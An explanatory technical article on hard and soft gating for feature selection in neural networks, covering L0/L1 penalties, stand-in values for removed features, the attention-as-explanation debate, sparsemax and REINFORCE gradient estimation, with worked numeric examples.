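# Hard and Soft Gates in Feature Selection: How Each Is Trained and What Each Shows About a Prediction

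## What is a gate, and what is it supposed to show about a prediction?

In statistics and machine learning, feature selection means finding which inputs a prediction needs. A feature is one input variable, such as a patient's temperature, a pixel in an image or a word in a review. The older reasons for selecting features are practical. Using fewer features makes measurement cheaper and computation faster, and often improves predictions on new data. Researchers now also use selection to explain predictions. If a model predicts as well from three features as from three hundred, those three are a plausible account of what the prediction depends on. Many neural-network methods select features with gates. A gate is a number that sets how much of one feature reaches the model.

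A model might predict pneumonia from temperature, cough and heart rate. One patient has a temperature of 39.2 °C, a cough (coded 1, with 0 for no cough) and a heart rate of 104, so the input vector is (39.2, 1, 104). The gate values for one input form a mask. Multiplying this input by the mask (1, 0, 1), entry by entry, gives (39.2, 0, 104), so the cough no longer reaches the model. If the predicted probability of pneumonia hardly changes, this patient's prediction apparently did not require the cough.

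The gates in that mask are hard: each is exactly 0 or exactly 1. A soft gate can also take any value in between. Under the soft mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.7), a fifth of the cough's value still gets through. Attention weights, which many neural networks use to weight parts of their input, are soft gates. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes selections, such as the one a hard mask makes, as coarse attributions, which give each feature a yes or no where other methods give it a score.

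### Where the gate values come from

The simplest approach, global selection, learns one mask for the whole dataset. A standard example is *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), which learns one gate per feature and uses the same gates for every patient. The method was developed with biomedical data in mind, where genes often outnumber samples. Global selection suits a laboratory that has to choose which ten genes to measure. It is less suited to explaining single cases because diagnostic pathways can differ between patients, as Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps note in *Hide&Seek* (2026). Instance-wise selection therefore allows a different mask for each input.

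When the mask varies with the input, a neural network called the selector usually computes it. The selector takes all the features as input and outputs gate values or their probabilities. A second network, the predictor, takes the masked input and outputs the prediction. Most methods train the two networks jointly on one loss, so that each can adapt to the other.

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) developed this arrangement for text. It trained a network to rate beers from written reviews. A selector, which the paper calls the generator, sampled a 0 or a 1 for every word and passed on only the words with a 1. These words were meant to form a rationale, a short excerpt that is enough to predict the rating, such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" for a beer with five stars for its look. The training data did not mark such phrases. On about a thousand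 reviews with sentence-level labels, 96% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a soft attention model that selected a similar share of the text. *Learning to Explain* (L2X; Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to other kinds of data and used it to explain existing models. It selected a fixed number of features per input and used a smooth approximation to the sampling. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, 2019) let that number vary between inputs and added a third network, a baseline, to help train the selector.

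### Coin flips with learned odds

A selector with hard gates usually outputs a probability for each feature. Each gate is then a Bernoulli variable, meaning that it is randomly set to 1 (open) with that probability and to 0 (closed) otherwise. Suppose the selector outputs (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) for the patient above. The gates are set independently, so the mask (1, 0, 1) has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about one half, and the other seven possible masks share the rest. During training, the predictor receives masks drawn from these eight. Afterwards, the probabilities can serve as the explanation. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability as statistical inference* that with independent Bernoulli gates, the average mask for an input equals the selector's output.

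The flips are independent only given the input. The probability for the cough gate may depend on the patient's temperature, but once the selector has produced its three numbers, the outcome of one flip doesn't affect the others. This is a limitation for text, because a rationale should consist of phrases, and independent flips can't ensure that neighboring words are selected together. Lei and colleagues also built a version in which each word's probability depends on the choices already made for earlier words. The gain was small, with precision for appearance rising from 94.8% to 96.3%.

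### The objective

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the true label, $m$ for the mask, $q_\beta(m \mid x)$ for the distribution over masks that the selector produces, and $f_\theta$ for the predictor. The usual training problem is

$$\min_{\theta,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q_\beta(m\mid x)}\Big[\,L\big(f_\theta(m\odot x),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_0\,\Big].$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the two expectations average over the training data and over the coin flips. The loss $L$ measures the predictor's error on the masked input, so it rises when the mask closes a gate that mattered to the prediction. The L0 count, $\lVert m\rVert_0$, is the number of open gates, and the constant λ is the penalty for each one.

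Suppose λ is 0.1, and that for our patient the loss is 0.20 with all three gates open, 0.22 with the cough gate closed, and 0.50 with only the temperature gate open. Adding 0.1 for each open gate gives totals of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.60. Closing the cough gate lowers the total because it raises the loss by only 0.02 and reduces the penalty by 0.10. Also closing the heart-rate gate would raise the loss by another 0.28, which is more than the 0.10 it removes from the penalty.

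Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favours a small selection. Senetaire and colleagues observe that the selector can then open every gate for every input, which allows good predictions but doesn't explain them. They also report that a good λ is hard to find in practice. L2X avoids this search by fixing the number of selected features at k, but the user has to choose k, and the model selects as many features for a patient whose diagnosis is obvious from one reading as for a difficult case. Lei and colleagues add a further term that penalises every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours unbroken phrases.

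Some papers reach this objective from information theory, others from the idea of a sufficient excerpt. Senetaire and colleagues show that text-rationale methods, L2X and INVASE are all instances of one probabilistic model. The methods differ in how they sample masks, how they limit the selection and what they substitute for a feature whose gate is closed.

### Why the count is awkward, and what an L1 penalty does instead

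Gradient descent trains a neural network by computing how the loss changes with a small change in each parameter, then moving every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It can't minimize the L0 count directly because the count's slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the count jumps. Moving a gate from 0.80 to 0.79, for example, leaves the count unchanged, and the count drops by one only when the gate reaches exactly zero. Trying every mask is also impractical. Three features allow only eight masks, but beer reviews in the data of Lei and colleagues average 145 words, and a review of that length has more than 10⁴³ masks.

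Treating each gate as a coin flip fixes the penalty but not the prediction loss. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) puts gates on a network's internal weights in order to prune it, and penalises the expected number of open gates. For Bernoulli gates, that number is the sum of the probabilities, which is 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.8 in the example. This penalty has a usable gradient, which pushes every probability down with the same constant strength, λ. *DiffPrune* (2020), another pruning method, also replaces the count of open gates with its expected value for this reason, and *GRAFT* (2026) applies a version of the penalty to input features in survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. The prediction loss is still a problem because it depends on all-or-nothing masks.

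An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the gates, while an L0 penalty counts the gates that are open (nonzero). The two are equal if every gate is 0 or 1, which is why the literature can describe INVASE in both ways. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) describes its penalty as L1 regularisation, and *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) writes it as an L0 count. The penalties differ when gates are soft. Lowering the cough gate from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the L1 penalty by 0.7λ but doesn't change the L0 penalty, because the gate is still open. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0 reduces the L1 penalty by only another 0.1λ, but reduces the L0 penalty by a full λ.

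The L1 penalty therefore falls whenever a gate shrinks, even one that should stay open, whereas the count falls only when a gate closes completely. L1's advantage is that it has a slope that training can use. In linear models, the L1 penalty (there known as the LASSO) produces exact zeros, but *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* reports that gradient descent with an L1 penalty on a neural network's input weights does not produce them in practice, so someone has to pick a cut-off afterwards.

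### What the selected set should satisfy

The objective is a means to an end that has a short formal statement. Let $S$ be a set of features and $x_S$ the values of those features for one input. Instance-wise selection looks for the smallest $S$ such that

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x).$$

Someone who knows only the selected values should assign the same probabilities to the outcome as someone who knows all the values. If the chance of pneumonia is 70% given all three measurements, and also 70% given only temperature and heart rate, the gate can leave out the cough.

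Real data can't be expected to satisfy the equality exactly, so methods minimise a distance between the two sides, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. For a given input, it equals the average of log p(y | x) minus the average of log p(y | x_S), with outcomes drawn from p(y | x) in both cases. The selection does not affect the first average, so minimising the divergence means minimising the average of −log p(y | x_S), which is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that receives only the selected features. Adding a penalty for each selected feature gives the objective above. L2X instead maximises the mutual information between k selected features and the output, where mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. This leads to the same average log-probability.

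For global selection, *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* gives conditions under which searching over Bernoulli probabilities has the same solution as searching over sets of features. The conditions are that there is a set of k features, each of which adds information even when all the others are known, and that nothing outside the set adds any once the set is known.

The formal goal requires the selected set to be sufficient, but its members need not be necessary. If the record holds the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, either one is enough and the choice between them is arbitrary. Probabilities can also agree by accident. If a patient's high temperature and normal heart rate cancel out, leaving exactly the average risk, the equation holds with no features selected. In training, the predictor only approximates p(y | x_S), and Jethani and colleagues show that a selector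 and predictor trained together can satisfy the objective by encoding the answer in the pattern of open gates.

### Explaining the data or explaining a model

The symbol p in the goal can be the distribution that the data come from, in which case the selection shows which measurements carry the information about who has pneumonia. It can also be the output of an already trained model, in which case the selection is a finding about the model. Suppose a software fault blanked out the cough field while a hospital was training its model. Cough may still be informative about pneumonia, so a selection that explains the data should keep it, but one that explains the hospital's model should leave it out because the model learned nothing from it.

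Senetaire and colleagues call the two uses "In-Situ" and "Post-Hoc". The beer-review system is in-situ because it learned from the reviewers' own ratings. L2X was designed for post-hoc use and takes a model's outputs as its target. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, discuss the same choice for Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a prediction among the features, and conclude that the right choice depends on the application. L2X trains a new predictor to imitate the original model's outputs instead of running that model on masked inputs, so it shows only that the selected features are sufficient for the new predictor.

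### What stands in for a removed feature

A closed gate removes a value from the input, and most models cannot run with a value missing, so something has to replace it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compared 26 explanation methods that work by removing features and found more than a dozen ways of handling the missing values. For the cough in the example, suppose that 40% of all patients cough, and 70% of those with this patient's temperature and heart rate. The main options are then as follows.

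| Stand-in | What the predictor receives | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Identical to "no cough" |
| Mean | 0.4 | A value that no patient has |
| Mask token | A special symbol outside the feature's range | Unfamiliar to a model trained on complete inputs |
| Random draw from all patients | 1 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | Can create combinations that do not occur in reality |
| Random draw from similar patients | 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | Requires a model of how the features depend on one another |

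The choice of stand-in value can change the explanation. If the stand-in is zero, the mask (1, 0, 1) changes the record of a patient with a cough to show no cough. Any change in the prediction then combines the effect of hiding whether the patient has a cough with the effect of falsely reporting that there is none. Training the predictor on masked inputs, as INVASE does, helps because the predictor can learn to treat zeros as missing values. A model trained only on complete records has not learned this, so its output on a masked record may mean very little.

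Covert and colleagues argue for drawing stand-in values from similar patients, because only this option agrees with the ordinary rules of probability. It is also the hardest option to carry out. Ellinson and colleagues accept the argument in principle but draw each feature separately from its overall distribution. Senetaire and colleagues consider the stand-in a weakness shared by the methods they unify. In their experiments, several random stand-ins per input led to more plausible selections than one fixed value.

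Some stand-ins do not remove the feature. Several image methods blur the unselected region, and Covert and colleagues object that the blurred pixels still depend on the originals, because blurring removes fine texture but leaves a mountain recognisable.

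## Does a small weight remove an input, and what does an exact zero guarantee?

Multiplying a feature by a small gate hides even less than blurring does, because the predictor can recover the feature completely. Suppose the patient's temperature in the running example, 39.2, is multiplied by a gate of 0.01, so the predictor receives 0.392. If the predictor's first layer multiplies by 100, it recovers 39.2. Rounding does not prevent this, because computers store 0.392 with about as many significant digits as 39.2.

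### Small gates can be undone

The same holds for any positive gate whose value is available to the predictor, since dividing $mx$ by $m$ gives $x$. Under global selection, each gate has the same value for every patient, so the predictor can learn the compensating weight during training. Under instance-wise selection, the gate may change from patient to patient while the predictor receives only the product. Exact recovery may then fail, but it is often unnecessary. For example, the cough input is 0 or 1, so any positive product means that the patient coughs, whether the gate is 0.2 or 0.001.

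Joint training can therefore lower an L1 penalty without removing anything. Most predictors begin by multiplying each input by a weight $w$, so a gated feature enters as $wmx$. Dividing the gate by any number $c$ and multiplying the weight by $c$ changes nothing:

$$(cw)\cdot\frac{m}{c}\cdot x \;=\; wmx.$$

The soft mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) has an L1 penalty of 1.8λ. Dividing all three gates by 100 and multiplying the matching weights by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the penalty to 0.018λ. Repeating this step can bring the penalty close to zero while all three features affect the predictions as much as before and the L0 count stays at three. A further penalty on large predictor weights limits this rescaling. The size of a gate then depends on the balance between the two penalties as well as on how useful the feature is.

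Attention weights can't all shrink together, because they add up to one. Networks usually compute them with the softmax function, which turns a score $s_i$ for each item into a weight:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Softmax turns scores of 1.0 for temperature, −0.5 for cough and 0.6 for heart rate into weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35. Lowering the cough's score to −5 still leaves it a weight of about 0.0015. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, note that a softmax weight reaches zero only for a score of minus infinity. An input with a small weight can also contribute a lot, because attention usually multiplies each weight by a vector. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural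 Models?*, therefore object that explanations based on attention cannot guarantee that the network ignores features with low scores.

### What an exact zero guarantees

A gate of exactly zero turns every value of a feature into the same number, and no later weight can separate the values again. Write $b$ for a fixed set of replacement values, so that the predictor receives

$$z = m\odot x+(1-m)\odot b.$$

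If two inputs agree on every feature whose gate is open, they produce the same $z$, so the predictor must give them the same output. For example, under the mask (1, 0, 1) with zeros as replacements, the patient values (39.2, 1, 104) and (39.2, 0, 104) both become (39.2, 0, 104). This is true for every predictor, so it doesn't need to be confirmed by experiment. The guarantee covers only features whose gates are closed. A predictor may ignore a feature it receives, so some selected features may play no part in the prediction.

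*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) calls hard selection promising because the selected inputs are "by construction responsible for model output". That argument depends on three conditions.

Closing a gate fully removes a word only if the gate acts on the raw input. Many text models first read the whole text and compute a vector for each word, called a hidden state, which also reflects the surrounding words. Closing the gate on the hidden state for "terrible" therefore leaves traces of the word in its neighbours' states. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, a language model with 12 layers. They estimated how strongly each hidden state responds to small changes in each input token (a word or piece of a word), and expressed the responses as shares. A token's median share in its own hidden state was 30.6%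 after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share in 30% of cases. Even so, a linear map could identify 93% of the tokens from their last-layer states. A heatmap can thus label the states with the right words and still mislead readers about what each state contains. The method of Lei and colleagues avoids this problem because its predictor receives only the selected words.

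The replacement value must carry no information about the value it replaces. For a given mask, a constant meets this requirement, but a blurred pixel does not. The network may still process the constant as if it were a real value, so that a zero for the cough has the same effect as "no cough". De Cao and colleagues point out that multiplying a word's vector by zero assumes that the zero vector carries no meaning in the network, and they train a replacement vector instead. Random replacements also meet the requirement if they depend only on the selected features. Two inputs that agree on those features then have the same distribution of outputs, though individual outputs can differ.

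The mask must also stay fixed, but the selector reads all the features, so changing an unselected one can change the mask. Suppose the selector always closes the cough gate but opens the heart-rate gate only for patients who cough. A patient with a cough gets the mask (1, 0, 1), and an otherwise identical patient without one gets (1, 0, 0). The predictor never receives the cough, but it receives a heart rate of 104 for the first patient and a zero for the second. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) distinguishes the information about the label in the selected values from the information in the choice of features, and uses the term encoding for cases where the choice adds information beyond the values. Global selection always keeps the mask fixed because every patient has the same one, so a hospital whose mask excludes the cough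 can be sure that coughing changes no patient's prediction.

### Noise can limit what scaling cannot

A soft gate can hide information if it mixes noise into the feature. Ellinson and colleagues build their gates this way. Their predictor receives

$$z=m\,x+(1-m)\,\hat{x},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is a random draw from the feature's overall distribution. Lowering the gate shrinks the feature and at the same time enlarges the noise. At a gate of 0.1, multiplying $z$ by 10 gives $x+9\hat{x}$. The feature has its original size again, but the noise is nine times as large.

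For a feature and noise that are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), the amount that gets through has an exact value. The signal has variance $m^2$ and the noise has variance $(1-m)^2$, and the formula for a normal signal in normal noise gives

$$I(x;z)=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{m^2}{(1-m)^2}\right)\text{ bits.}$$

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The table also shows the fraction of the feature's variance that the best possible guess from $z$ would explain, $m^2/(m^2+(1-m)^2)$.

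| Gate | Information passed | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00007 bits | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.009 bits | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 50% |
| 0.9 | 3.2 bits | 98.8% |

With scaling alone, a predictor given the gate's value could explain 100% of the variance in every row. Noise also makes an L1 penalty on the gates meaningful, because a larger weight in the predictor enlarges the noise along with the feature.

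The amounts in the table can add up across features. Suppose 81 pixels have the same value, and each has a gate of 0.1 and its own noise. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, and together they pass 0.5 bits about that value, as much as one pixel with a gate of 0.5.

The noise must also make different values hard to tell apart, and it may fail to do this for a yes-or-no feature. The cough feature is 0 or 1, and so is a replacement drawn from the other patients. With a gate of 0.1, $z$ is 0.1 if only this patient coughs, 0.9 if only the drawn patient does, 1 if both do and 0 if neither does. A predictor that has learned the gate's value can therefore recover this patient's cough value from $z$ without error.

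*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of mixture to explain image classifiers that are already trained. Its method, information-bottleneck attribution, mixes noise into the output of one of the network's middle layers. The noise has the same mean and variance as that output. For each image, the method searches for gates that keep the classification loss low while passing as few bits as possible. The search starts with every gate at about 0.993, so almost everything gets through, and takes ten optimisation steps. Adding up the bits at each position gives a heatmap with scores in bits. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces receive up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree receives close to zero.

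The method can only estimate a region's information, but the estimate is never too low, so if it is zero, the network can classify the image without information from that region. The network may still use the region when there is no noise, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if a photograph shows two dogs, one may be enough for the label, so the method may discard the other even if the original network responds to both. The gates also act on a layer whose positions already combine neighbouring pixels, so they do not correspond to exact regions of the raw image.

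The researchers tested the heatmaps on 11,849 photographs in which a box marks the object. For a box of $n$ pixels, they measured the share of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the share was 62%, compared with 47% for the best of the other methods and 17% for random scores. Heatmaps score higher on this test when they highlight the object, but the classifier may rely on the background, such as the tracks under a train.

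### The debate over attention as explanation

Ordinary attention has neither exact zeros nor added noise, but researchers often presented its weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace tested this practice on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Most of their results are for a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and computes a hidden state for each word.

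They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 with the LSTM and about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that computes each state from a single word. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the figures were about 0.1 and 0.65. The difference fits their explanation that the LSTM's hidden states mix words, so the weight on a state can't be read as the weight on a single word.

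They then kept the hidden states of a trained network and replaced its attention weights. For each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that differed by nearly the maximum their measure allows. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacements highlighted "was", but the prediction barely changed. Attention behaved more as expected in hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in such notes are almost enough to determine the diagnosis.

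Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced the replacement weights. Choosing weights separately for each text allows a lot of freedom, since an average IMDb review has 179 weights to adjust and the output is a single number. They instead trained a complete second model, an adversary, to match the original model's predictions while giving different attention weights. They also trained models with equal weights on all words to check whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them). Wiegreffe and Pinter set those datasets aside, arguing that attention doesn't explain predictions when the task doesn't need it.

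In a further test, they gave each model's attention weights to a simple network that processes every word separately. Weights that reflect which words matter for the task should help this network too. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect classification. The adversaries in the last column were trained with a larger reward for differing from the original model than those in the middle column.

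| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights | Adversary | Simple network, learned attention | Simple network, adversary's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The adversaries scored about as well as the original models with clearly different attention. This supports Jain and Wallace's doubt that attention weights give a faithful explanation, meaning one that correctly shows what a prediction depended on. But the learned weights helped the simple network, while the adversary's weights harmed it on three of the four datasets, so learned attention does contain information about which words matter for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention's value as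 an explanation depends on whether the user wants a faithful explanation or only a plausible one. The adversaries matter more for the question of removal, because they show that an important word can get a low weight in a model that predicts about as well as the original.

Later studies extended the debate to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which outputs a weighted sum of vectors. Brunner and colleagues proved that if a text has at least two more tokens than these vectors have dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights generally give exactly the same output. In BERT, the vectors have 64 dimensions, so the result applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) replied that the proof overlooks how a head computes its weights.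 The head derives them from other vectors, called keys, whose size also affects whether the weights are unique.

Other researchers questioned the purpose of using attention weights as explanations. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that people who want to know how much each input word matters should use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention agrees well with measures of feature importance. Even on these tasks, their experiments with human participants showed that attention maps were unsuitable for increasing people's trust in a model and reliance on it. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still describes the usefulness of raw attention weights as debated, and proposes building them into established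 explanation methods.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. These tokens seem to help models retain context. At the strongest setting, attention to them rose by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, and they showed signs of getting worse in the larger LLaMA model. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The evidence is limited because they ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds and confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, whereas they report the lack of effect at distances of 40 to 90.

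### Sparsemax: exact zeros without sampling

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement for softmax that can give exact zeros. Like softmax, it always gives the same weights for the same scores, so training needs no coin flips. Sparsemax returns the non-negative weights adding up to one that lie closest to the scores. To find them, it subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

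$$\text{sparsemax}_i(s)=\max(0,\;s_i-\tau),$$

with τ chosen so that the weights add up to one. For the earlier scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.3. Temperature gets a weight of 0.7, cough gets 0 and heart rate gets 0.3, where softmax gave 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35. With only two items, a lead of 1 in the scores is enough to give one of them all the weight.

Gradient descent can train through sparsemax because the weights change in proportion to the scores as long as the same items stay above the threshold. A small change in the score of an item below the threshold has no effect on the output, so the gradient for that score is zero. Training then gets no signal from that example about whether to include the item again.

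Sparsemax attention, which can assign weights of exactly zero, was about as accurate as softmax attention on a natural language inference dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs (82.2% versus 82.1%). In one example, the task was to determine whether a sentence about a boy on a camel implies that a boy is riding an animal. The sparsemax network gave non-zero weights only to "rides", "on" and "camel". But these weights applied to the hidden states of a recurrent network, each of which also depends on earlier words, so words with zero weight could still affect the answer.

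Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse attention narrows a prediction to a few input words. They measured how widely the influence on each hidden state was spread over the input, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). For an LSTM on IMDb reviews, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. When they made attention sparser, its correlation with the importance of input words fell. They suggest that the network may spread its information over different hidden states. They also mention a contrary result by Treviso and Martins (2020), who used a different measure and found that sparsity made attention more useful for explanation.

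More recent work uses sparse attention to trace how information moves through a transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes training methods that apply an L0 penalty to attention patterns. One keeps the prediction loss equal to an ordinary model's, and a later study adapted it to already trained language models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a small example with two transformers that both learned to add two-digit numbers. Attention was widely dispersed in the ordinary one. In the sparse one, it went first to the digits being added and then, in the next layer, to the carry if there was one. For a fixed attention pattern, a zero guarantees that the attention head passes nothing directly from one position to another in that layer. Zeros rule out any influence of an input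 word on the prediction only if every path from the word to the output contains one.

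## How can a network learn from a sampled yes or no?

Sparsemax is deterministic, but most selectors with hard gates sample each gate's value at random, so they can't be trained in the usual way. Networks usually compute gradients by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works back through the calculation, multiplying the slopes of the steps. This works for the predictor, because its output changes smoothly with its parameters for a given mask, but not for the selector, because the random sampling lies between its output and the loss.

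A computer samples a gate by drawing a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and opening the gate if $u$ is below the probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 0.3, the gate opens. It would also have opened at a $p$ of 0.49 or 0.51, so the slope of the gate with respect to $p$ is zero. Backpropagation multiplies the other slopes by this zero, so the selector gets no signal, however bad the mask was. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (Sornwanee, 2026) notes that averaging over many draws doesn't help, since the average of zeros is still zero.

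The expected loss does have a useful slope. Write $L(1)$ for the loss with the gate open and $L(0)$ for the loss with it closed. The expected loss is $pL(1)+(1-p)L(0)$, a straight line in $p$ with slope

$$L(1)-L(0).$$

If $L(1)$ is 1 and $L(0)$ is 2, the gradient is −1, so training should raise $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the gate only when $u$ falls between those two values, which happens in 1% of draws. The loss falls by 1 in those draws, so the expected loss falls by 0.01. Backpropagation misses this because it differentiates each draw separately, and in almost every draw a small enough change in $p$ leaves the gate unchanged.

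### The exact gradient for many gates

With $d$ independent gates, the expected loss is a sum over all $2^d$ masks:

$$v(p)=\sum_{m\in\{0,1\}^d} L(m)\prod_{i=1}^d p_i^{m_i}(1-p_i)^{1-m_i}.$$

The average loss is a straight line in each gate's probability when the others stay fixed, so it is smooth everywhere. The slope for gate $i$ is the average loss with that gate open minus the average loss with it closed, both taken over the flips of the other gates. The randomness is useful during training, but for a single input no mixture of masks has a lower average loss than the best single mask, because a straight line reaches its lowest point at one of its ends. Sornwanee shows that every mask an optimal set of probabilities can produce is itself optimal.

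Computing the gradient exactly takes one run of the predictor for every possible mask, which is infeasible for a beer review of 145 words. Sampling takes less computation. *Advancing Optimal Subset Oracle via Learning Relaxation of Neural Set Functions* (2026), which trains networks to choose subsets of items, draws the other items at random and compares the results with item $i$ included and with it left out. This comparison is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average. If all the gates of the beer review share one random mask, it takes 146 runs, one for the mask and one for each of the 145 gates switched in turn, which is still a lot of computation for one review in one training step.

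### The score-function estimator

A different estimate needs only one run. Write $q(m)$ for the probability of mask $m$. Only $q$ depends on $p$, so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\sum_m q(m)L(m)=\sum_m L(m)\,\frac{\partial q(m)}{\partial p}.$$

Sampling can't estimate the right-hand side yet, because it isn't an average over masks drawn from $q$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(m)$ turns it into one:

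$$\sum_m q(m)\,L(m)\,\frac{\partial q(m)/\partial p}{q(m)}=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q}\!\left[L(m)\,\frac{\partial \log q(m)}{\partial p}\right].$$

The last step uses the rule that the slope of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's slope divided by the quantity itself. Statisticians call the slope of the log-probability the score. The method draws a mask, runs the predictor once and multiplies the loss by the score. It is called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Lei and colleagues used it to train their beer-review selector.

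For one gate, the score is $1/p$ if the gate opens and $-1/(1-p)$ if it stays closed. The estimate is therefore $L(1)/p$ with probability $p$ and $-L(0)/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$. The probabilities cancel the denominators, so the average is $L(1)-L(0)$, the exact gradient. The loss does not need to be differentiable with respect to the mask.

An estimate can be correct on average and still be very noisy. The table uses $p=0.5$ and the losses from above, first unchanged, then with 100 added to both, then with 1.5 subtracted from both.

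| Loss if open, if closed | Estimate if open | Estimate if closed | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | −4 | −1 | 9 |
| 101, 102 | 202 | −204 | −1 | 41,209 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, an open gate gives an estimate of 2, which would lower $p$ even though open is the better choice. A closed gate gives −4, which raises $p$ by twice as much, so the steps move $p$ in the right direction only on average. Averaging 900 flips reduces the typical error to 0.1. Adding 100 to both losses raises the number of flips needed for the same precision to about 4.1 million, even though the open gate is still better by the same amount.

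### What a baseline does

The number subtracted in the last row is a baseline. Subtracting it causes no bias because the score averages to zero. This follows because the probabilities of all masks always add up to one, so their slopes add up to zero. *PACER* (2026), which uses REINFORCE to search for causal graphs, states that the baseline must not depend on the current sample for this argument to hold. The baseline may depend on the patient and the true diagnosis, since neither changes with the coin flips.

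For a single gate and a baseline $b$, the variance is

$$\frac{\big[(1-p)L(1)+pL(0)-b\big]^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The best baseline is therefore $(1-p)L(1)+pL(0)$, which weights each loss by the probability of the other outcome. It equals the expected loss only when $p$ is one half, as in the table. *ABC* (2026) gives an example in which the expected value is a harmful baseline. One action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. If the probability of the rewarded action is above two thirds, subtracting the exact expected reward makes the variance larger than subtracting nothing. At a probability of 0.9, it is 64 times as large, because the best baseline is 0.1, which is much closer to 0 than to 0.9. Computing the best baseline for a gate requires knowing both losses, which would be enough to compute the gradient directly.

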